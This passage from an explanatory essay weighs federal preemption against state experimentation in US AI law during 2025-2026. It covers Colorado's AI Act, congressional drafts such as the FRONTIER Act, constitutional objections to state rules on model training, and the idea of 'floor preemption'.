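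Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Trump administration then turned to executive action. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws, such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. The courts had not settled the question by the end of November.

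xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled or the act had taken effect, the governor signed a milder replacement. The original act dealt largely with automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, whose effects stay within the state much more than those of a frontier model. It would therefore have been a fairly good local trial, but now nobody will learn from Colorado whether its stricter requirements would have worked.

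Congress has produced many drafts but no law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft, the Great American AI Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would have turned the leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In that sense the states had already served as a model. California's law had been in force for only five months, though, so Congress could copy its text but knew very little about its effects, much as Arkansas copied the ice law.

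In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill aims to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If the goal is to learn from local trials, this is an odd choice, because these are the areas where they could measure most. States could still regulate organizations that use AI and set conditions for their own purchases, so the trial in the 30 regions could probably go ahead.

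A draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September went further and would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

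The best argument for a national rule is that frontier AI crosses state lines. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, Frazier points out that a developer can't train a separate model for each state. A state that regulates training therefore regulates it for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. He considers this unconstitutional, though he admits that scholars and courts disagree about which part of the Constitution sets the limit. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer makes the political version of the argument, saying that the ideal of states as laboratories fails when one or two large states impose their standard on everyone. He names California and New York.

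Frazier and Thierer are right that a state rule on training can't be an independent experiment. It can still be a good rule, because the protection it gives still counts when it extends to other states. Frazier's point applies poorly to reporting and disclosure, which a company can vary from state to state. California's SB 53 has had little visible effect on models' safeguards, so the rest of the country has not had to accept much of what Thierer worries about so far.

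A single national rule would also make the rule's effects harder to measure, because there would be no American state without it to use for comparison. Researchers would have to compare the United States with Europe or China, which differ from it in many other ways and use many of the same models.

How much variety is desirable depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose any government that writes an AI safety rule has a 30% chance of getting it badly wrong. If ten states each write their own and their mistakes are independent, at least one will almost certainly get it right, which is ideal for finding a good rule that others can copy. But there is also a 97% chance that at least one will get it badly wrong. If one failure harms everybody, that is much worse than the 30% risk from a single national rule.

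This favours a uniform minimum for training and releasing frontier models, while leaving states free to try different ways of reporting, auditing and responding. LawAI, a legal research group, took a similar position on the June draft, calling for narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. It has also proposed dividing authority between the states and the federal government in stages over several years. That fits Callander and Harstad's advice to harmonize after the trials, whereas the June draft would have overridden the states first. But waiting for trials to finish before setting any national minimum would be dangerous, because a catastrophe might come first.

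Such a compromise has become more likely since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill with narrower preemption to pass early in 2027, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks a federal standard is possible but doesn't expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does.

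A federal floor would let states test stricter rules against the national minimum, but nobody could test whether the minimum itself was useful. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A state might require reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law, and without evidence from trials, a court would have little basis for deciding which law protects people better.
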